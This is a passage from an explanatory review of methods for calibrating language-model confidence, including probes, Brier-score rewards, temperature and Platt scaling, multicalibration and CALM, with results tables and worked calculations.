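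The proposed reason is that a single confidence number combines two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a model has to calculate from a contract when a notice period ends. It might choose the wrong clause, or choose the right one and miscount the days. Training only on finding clauses doesn't teach the model how often it miscounts. The paper therefore separates confidence into uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about where the evidence is. With this change, supervised fine-tuning was enough to restore transfer between the families.

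Steyvers and colleagues' results only partly fit this division. Training on trivia lowered accuracy on mathematics but still improved ECE. Training on trivia, mathematics and MMLU-Pro together also worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone. But the researchers removed the passages that come with TriviaQA, so the model had to recall the answers. None of the training tasks involved finding an answer in a text, which may be where the conflict arises.

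### Probes that carry over the wrong level of confidence

A model's internal activations may contain a signal that transfers better than the numbers it writes. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested this with linear probes, small classifiers that read the activations while the model itself stays unchanged. The probe's output is

confidence = σ(w · h + b),

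where h is the list of activations at the last token of the question, averaged over the model's layers, w and b are the trained weights, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe gives its estimate before the model has written anything.

The target is therefore the model's chance of answering the question correctly, not whether a particular answer is right. The researchers estimated this chance from 100 sampled answers and scored each probe by the average squared difference between its confidence and that estimate. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a probe that outputs 70% scores 0 on this measure but 0.21 on an ordinary Brier score, so the two scores aren't comparable.

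The table shows these scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Lower is better, and the last row gives the result of choosing confidence values at random.

| Probe trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.107 |
| SimpleQA | 0.569 | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.728 |
| GSM8K | 0.257 | 0.863 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.133 |
| MMLU | 0.174 | 0.273 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
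| TriviaQA and GSM8K | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
| Random values | 0.264 | 0.301 | 0.320 | 0.306 | 0.302 |

The worst scores are far worse than random and close to what a probe would get by predicting the average accuracy of its training set for every question. The model got 96% of GSM8K right but only 4% of SimpleQA. Always predicting 96% on SimpleQA or 4% on GSM8K would score roughly 0.85, and the actual scores were 0.863 and 0.853. The probes seem to have carried over little more than the average difficulty of their training questions.

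The same effect makes some good scores less impressive. On GSM8K, predicting 96% for every problem would score no higher than about 0.04, so the 0.029 scored by the probe trained on GSM8K isn't strong evidence that it can recognise hard problems.

Probes generally did better on questions from a field similar to the one they were trained on. The TriviaQA probe scored 0.089 on SimpleQA (lower is better), about a tenth of the GSM8K probe's score. Transfer to a different field depended on the model as well as the training data. The TriviaQA probe worked well on GSM8K for gpt-oss-20b, but the equivalent probe for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 0.241. Training a probe on both TriviaQA and GSM8K helped on MMLU for gpt-oss-20b, but for Qwen3-8B it gave a worse MMLU score than training on either dataset alone.

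For gpt-oss-20b, asking the model how likely it was to answer correctly was safer than using a probe trained on a different domain. Without any training, its stated confidence scored 0.189 on SimpleQA and 0.080 on MMLU, where it did slightly better than the probe trained on MMLU. This doesn't hold for every model, because Qwen3-8B's stated confidence scored 0.467 on SimpleQA, worse than random.

### Rewarding a model for honest doubt

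Reinforcement learning usually gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier score from this reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

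This formula might seem to reward a model for giving answers that are certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence, since its confidence would then be perfect. The expected reward shows why it doesn't. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating its honest confidence, which scores p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0, which is never better than an honest attempt.

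Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it lacks this second guarantee. Under log loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%. Giving more weight to correct answers shrinks this range but never removes it, because log loss has no upper limit. The guarantee requires a bounded rule such as the Brier score.

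Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. The results for the six datasets are averages.

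| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets accuracy | Other sets ECE | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

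The model trained with the Brier term distinguished right from wrong answers almost as well on the other sets (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69). Its calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.03 to 0.21, though this was still about half the ECE of the untrained model. The separate classifier, a second model trained to predict whether answers were right, had nearly the same ECE as the single model on the other sets but a much lower AUROC. The researchers hypothesize that the single model generalizes better partly because it reasons about its uncertainty before stating a number.

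These results are also relevant to the claim that training on retrieval doesn't help with reasoning. HotpotQA questions depend on finding evidence in paragraphs, while two of the six other sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, consist of mathematics problems. The average improvement makes a complete failure to transfer unlikely, but the results on mathematics could still be poor. The training method also differs from the supervised fine-tuning in *Confidence is Not Universal*.

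When Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, ECE on mathematics was 0.10 with the Brier term and 0.26 with the ordinary reward. A variant first trained on 500 examples of written reasoning about uncertainty was the best calibrated, including on unfamiliar subjects. However, its accuracy on those subjects fell considerably, possibly because the extra training stage erased some of its earlier knowledge.

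The paper's summary that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration is only partly right. On HotpotQA, the ordinary reward lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose by 23 points. But the model's stated confidence became useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. This is consistent with the model claiming 100% confidence in every answer, which would also make its ECE equal to its error rate. Its ECE was 0.37 at 63.0% accuracy and 0.46 at 53.9%.

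Other reasoning models don't all behave this way. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, 2025) tested six of them on six datasets and found that extended reasoning was associated with more accurate stated confidence. Those were finished models that had been through several stages of training, whereas Damani and colleagues applied a single reward to a base model that had never learned to state its confidence.

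## How does recalibrating a general-purpose model compare with fine-tuning?

A fine-tuned model is trained on labelled examples from the setting where people will use it, while the general-purpose model it is compared with usually gets none. If the fine-tuned model is better calibrated, the improvement could come from having those labels rather than from fine-tuning itself, and recalibrating the general-purpose model on the same examples might achieve it too. A fair comparison uses the same labelled examples for both models. It also includes recalibrating the fine-tuned model, since repeated training on a small dataset often leaves a model overconfident.

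Piccolo and colleagues came close to this standard in their emotion study, and found no detectable difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between recalibrated decision models and recalibrated encoders trained on the same dataset. CogCalib's advantage over temperature scaling comes from a different comparison, in which Wang and colleagues applied the temperature to a model they had already fine-tuned. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuned models directly with recalibrated versions of the original models.

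### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by the same positive number T before converting them to probabilities. If the answer options have logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of option i becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose four options have logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of T = 1, the model's confidence in the first option is 54.6 / 65.7 = 83%. At T = 2 it falls to 7.4 / 12.8 = 58%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 98%. The first option remains the most probable at every temperature, so accuracy doesn't change.

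Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every answer to two-way questions but gets only 80% right. Log loss is lowest at a confidence of 80%. The gap between the two logits must shrink from ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 to ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39, so the temperature is 2.94 / 1.39 = 2.1.

### Four models, recalibrated or fine-tuned

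Jin and colleagues recalibrated and fine-tuned four open models on a mixture of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. The table shows two kinds of fine-tuning. One penalised high confidence with a weight of only 0.00001, so it was close to ordinary fine-tuning. The other, calibration-aware fine-tuning, added a loss term that pushes confidence towards measured accuracy.

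| Model | Accuracy, recalibrated | ECE, recalibrated | Accuracy, near-ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, near-ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, calibration-aware | ECE, calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 66.8% | 0.022 | 74.2% | 0.213 | 71.7% | 0.241 |
| Vicuna-7B | 44.7% | 0.029 | 53.4% | 0.247 | 56.4% | 0.239 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.7% | 0.059 | 69.9% | 0.236 | 69.4% | 0.237 |
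| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 0.056 | 67.0% | 0.273 | 67.2% | 0.245 |

The recalibrated models were much better calibrated than the fine-tuned ones but 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate. The two lowest ECEs are about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on a test of 2,000 questions. Temperature scaling took less than a minute per model.

This is a strong result for recalibration, but the fine-tuned models had some disadvantages. They trained for five passes over at most 3,000 questions, which may have made them overconfident. Jin and colleagues didn't tune the weight of the calibration-aware loss for these questions. The two methods also used different questions from the dataset. Most importantly, the comparison leaves out fine-tuned models with their own temperature, which might have combined the higher accuracy with a low ECE. The results therefore show that recalibration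 beats these forms of fine-tuning on calibration, but not that a developer should skip fine-tuning.

### One temperature for law and mathematics

A single temperature can't correct underconfidence in one subject and overconfidence in another at the same time. In the earlier example, a model gives 80% confidence to every answer but gets 95% of the law questions and 65% of the mathematics questions right. If all the questions have two options, the best single temperature for an even mix of the two subjects is T = 1, which leaves every answer at 80% confidence.

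Using a separate temperature for each subject makes confidence match accuracy in both, provided the system knows which subject each question belongs to. In law, the gap between the logits has to grow from ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, so T = 0.47. In mathematics, it has to shrink from 1.39 to ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62, so T = 2.2.

### Multicalibration and doubts in the model's reasoning

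Multicalibration generalizes this idea. It requires confidence to match accuracy within every group of answers that the developer has chosen, not just overall. The groups can overlap, so a question about medical regulation can count as both law and medicine. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, define the error in a group as

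error = Σₚ (share of the group's answers with confidence p) × (p − their accuracy)².

This has to be small for every group, with a looser limit for small groups. The basic algorithm repeats three steps until all the groups are within their limits:

1. For each combination of group and confidence level, multiply its share of all answers by the squared gap between confidence and accuracy.
2. Find the combination with the largest product.
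3. Replace the confidence of those answers with their measured accuracy.

In the law and mathematics example, each subject contains half of the answers and has a gap of 0.15, so the product for each subject is 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125. Each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly this product on the data used to fit the correction, so the two together lower it by 0.0225, from 0.16 to 0.1375, as calculated earlier.

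Grouping answers by subject can still hide errors within a subject, so Fedorova and colleagues also grouped them by features of the model's written reasoning. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answer questions from four benchmarks, then asked it whether each answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to "True" as its initial confidence. To identify the features, they had Google's Gemma4-31B answer ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim.

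Computer security questions show why this helps. After a correction by topic, 87 of the test answers to these questions had a confidence between 70% and 80%. Their average confidence was 76.1% and their accuracy 74.7%, so they looked well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% on the 34 answers where the reasoning had treated several possibilities as plausible, and 90.6% on the other 53, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups. Fedorova and colleagues picked this example as an illustration, but even with only 34 answers, the first group's gap between confidence and accuracy is larger than chance would easily produce.

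The same pattern appeared in all six MMLU topics the researchers plotted: computer security, human development, the psychology of learning, nutrition, human geography and applied ethics. Among answers with an initial confidence of 90–100%, confidence after one correction for all of MMLU was still too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't. A single correction can't fix this, because it treats all answers with the same initial confidence alike.

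The next table shows Brier scores on new questions. PopQA consists of short questions about specific people, places and works. The second row is a baseline calculated by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy.

| Confidence | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Overall accuracy for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
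| One correction for the whole benchmark | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Corrected by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Corrected by features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Corrected by both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a single correction was barely better than giving every answer the same confidence. It corrected the average confidence, but the initial confidence contained little information about which answers were right. The reasoning provided some of that information, so grouping by reasoning helped more than grouping by topic on every benchmark except PopQA.

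Topics mattered most on PopQA. After the single correction, the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy was still about 66 points in the worst topic. Correcting by topic reduced the gap to 30 points, which is still far from reliable. Some of the remaining gap could be noise, because some topics contain few questions.

### Corrections from another domain

Fedorova and colleagues say the most significant limitation of their method is that it needs labelled data representative of the domain. In their transfer tests, a single correction fitted on PopQA worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.439. Qwen3-8B got 21% of PopQA right but 83% of MMLU, so the PopQA correction lowered the model's confidence far too much on MMLU. Using MMLU's correction on PopQA also worsened the score, from 0.382 to 0.464.

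Corrections transferred well between similar benchmarks. The MMLU correction lowered the score on MMLU-Pro from 0.359 to 0.187, close to the 0.184 from MMLU-Pro's own correction. Corrections based on features of the reasoning also transferred better than those based on topics. The PopQA correction based only on those features gave a score of 0.240 on MMLU, so it did little harm but didn't help.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, report much better transfer. Their method expresses corrected confidence in words. It estimates the confidence in an answer, corrects the estimate, looks up hedging phrases that convey the corrected value, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. For the correction it uses Platt scaling:

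corrected logit = w × original logit + b,

where the logit of a confidence p is ln(p / (1 − p)). With two options, temperature scaling is the special case in which w = 1/T and b = 0. The extra parameter b matters when a model is very overconfident. If answers at 80% confidence are right only 20% of the time, no temperature can bring confidence below 50%, but w = 1 and b = −2.77 bring it to exactly 20%. In a comparison averaged over five models and three datasets, with sampling consistency as the source of confidence, Platt scaling lowered ECE from 0.267 to 0.060 and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.080.

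The researchers fitted the correction on one of three datasets and tested the rewritten answers on all of them. A panel of three small language models judged how confident each answer sounded. The table shows how much ECE fell when the correction used sampling consistency.

| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
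| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every correction helped on every dataset, probably because the models were overconfident on all three, by 18 points on MMLU and 33 on each of the others. Lowering confidence therefore helped everywhere, even if it was lowered by the wrong amount. This is an easier test than transfer between PopQA and MMLU, and it doesn't show that a correction would help in a domain where the model is underconfident.

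Corrections learned on another dataset sometimes appear to reduce calibration error more than corrections learned on the dataset being tested. Yeh and colleagues explain that a correction has little to learn from when the model is only slightly overconfident on a dataset. Their strongest example, the 62% reduction for MMLU, is doubtful because the published reductions imply different starting ECEs on MMLU: 0.21 in the first row, 0.18 in the second and 0.33 in the third. The starting error can't depend on which dataset the correction came from.

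Jin and colleagues designed CALM, a bilevel method, to avoid corrections tied to one dataset by changing the model itself. The lower level trains the model on correct answers with the usual log loss. The upper level gives each token in the vocabulary its own scale and shift, instead of one shared temperature, and adjusts them to spread the model's probability more evenly over the possible answers. The upper level needs no labels, but because it only lowers confidence, it offers no obvious remedy for underconfidence.

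In their main test, the researchers trained CALM or fitted a temperature on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, then measured calibration on the multiple-choice questions. The CALM figures below are averages over three runs.

| Model | ECE, original | Best temperature for these questions | Temperature from Alpaca | ECE, Alpaca temperature | ECE, CALM | Accuracy change, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
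| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.53 | 0.251 | 0.110 | −4.9 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.095 | 0.040 | +0.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 1.98 | 1.48 | 0.061 | 0.089 | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 6.44 | 2.00 | 0.274 | 0.149 | −8.7 |

For Llama and Vicuna, the temperature fitted on Alpaca was below 1, so it raised confidence when the models were already overconfident. Alpaca differs from the test data in both format and subject, so this is a hard test. CALM improved average ECE for all four models, but Llama's and Mistral's results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 0.085 and 0.121), and both lost accuracy. CALM's settings also seem to have been chosen using the test results, since the ECEs listed for the chosen settings are identical to those reported as findings. This would make CALM look better than it is.

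CALM's advantage was smaller on open-ended questions. After training with CALM on PopQA, the four models had an average ECE of 0.067 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.085 for the original models and 0.111 for the best calibration-aware fine-tuning. The test had only 300 questions, few enough for chance alone to produce an ECE of several hundredths.

### Better calibration without better discrimination

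A correction that keeps answers in the same order can't improve discrimination within a domain, but separate corrections can improve AUROC when the domains are pooled. In this invented example, the model is underconfident in law and overconfident in mathematics:

| Answer | Outcome | Original confidence | After separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | Right | 60% | 75% |
| Law 2 | Wrong | 50% | 65% |
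| Law 3 | Right | 40% | 55% |
| Mathematics 1 | Wrong | 95% | 45% |
| Mathematics 2 | Right | 90% | 35% |
| Mathematics 3 | Wrong | 85% | 25% |

AUROC is 0.50 in each subject before and after. In the pooled set, the right answer has higher confidence in 3 of the 9 pairs of right and wrong answers before and in 6 after, so AUROC rises from 0.33 to 0.67. This helps someone deciding which of the six answers to check, but not a lawyer who sees only the law answers.

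When a question has more than two options, temperature scaling can change how some answers to different questions rank by confidence, because the scaled confidence also depends on how the model divides its probability among the other options. But scaling adds no new information about the question, so there is little reason to expect a large gain.

Yeh and colleagues' results fit this limit. Correcting the confidence that the original wording expressed changed AUROC little, from 0.513 to 0.533 on MMLU, from 0.498 to 0.488 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 0.610 to 0.600 on TruthfulQA. Replacing that confidence with sampling consistency raised it to 0.636, 0.588 and 0.664, respectively.

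Fine-tuning can do more than recalibration because it can change what information the model uses from the question. On RTL.lu, temperature scaling could have removed most of the untuned 8B Ministral model's overconfidence, but the model's confidence would then have been close to 54% on nearly every comment. Its Brier score would have been about 0.25, compared with 0.162 after fine-tuning. Recalibration is therefore most attractive when the general-purpose model is already accurate and is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

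### How many labelled answers does a correction need?

A correction can't be more precise than the measured accuracy behind it. If a model gets 80% of n labelled answers right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n).

With 100 answers, the margin of error on accuracy is about 8 points, so a model measured at 80% could have a true accuracy from 72% to 88%. For the model that gives 95% confidence to every two-way answer, the right temperature could then be from 1.5 to 3.1. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 answers, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,500.

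These numbers apply separately to each domain that has its own correction. Twenty medical specialties would need about 5,000 labelled answers in total for a margin of 5 points in each. Correcting ten confidence levels separately within each specialty would need about 50,000.

When there are few labeled answers, a correction shared across domains can be a better choice than a separate one for each domain, even though it ignores differences between them. At 80% accuracy, a correction based on 100 answers is off by about 3 percentage points on average, and one based on 25 answers is off by about 6. A separate correction is worth having only if the shared correction's error for that domain is larger than this.

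Fine-tuning and recalibration both need labelled data, so using labels for one leaves fewer for the other. A company with 500 labelled contract clauses could use all of them to recalibrate a general-purpose model, with a margin of error of 3.5 points at 80% accuracy. If it fine-tunes on 400 and keeps 100 for recalibration, the margin grows to 8 points, and fine-tuning has to improve accuracy or discrimination enough to make up for the less precise recalibration. Either way, the company needs more labelled clauses to test the result.
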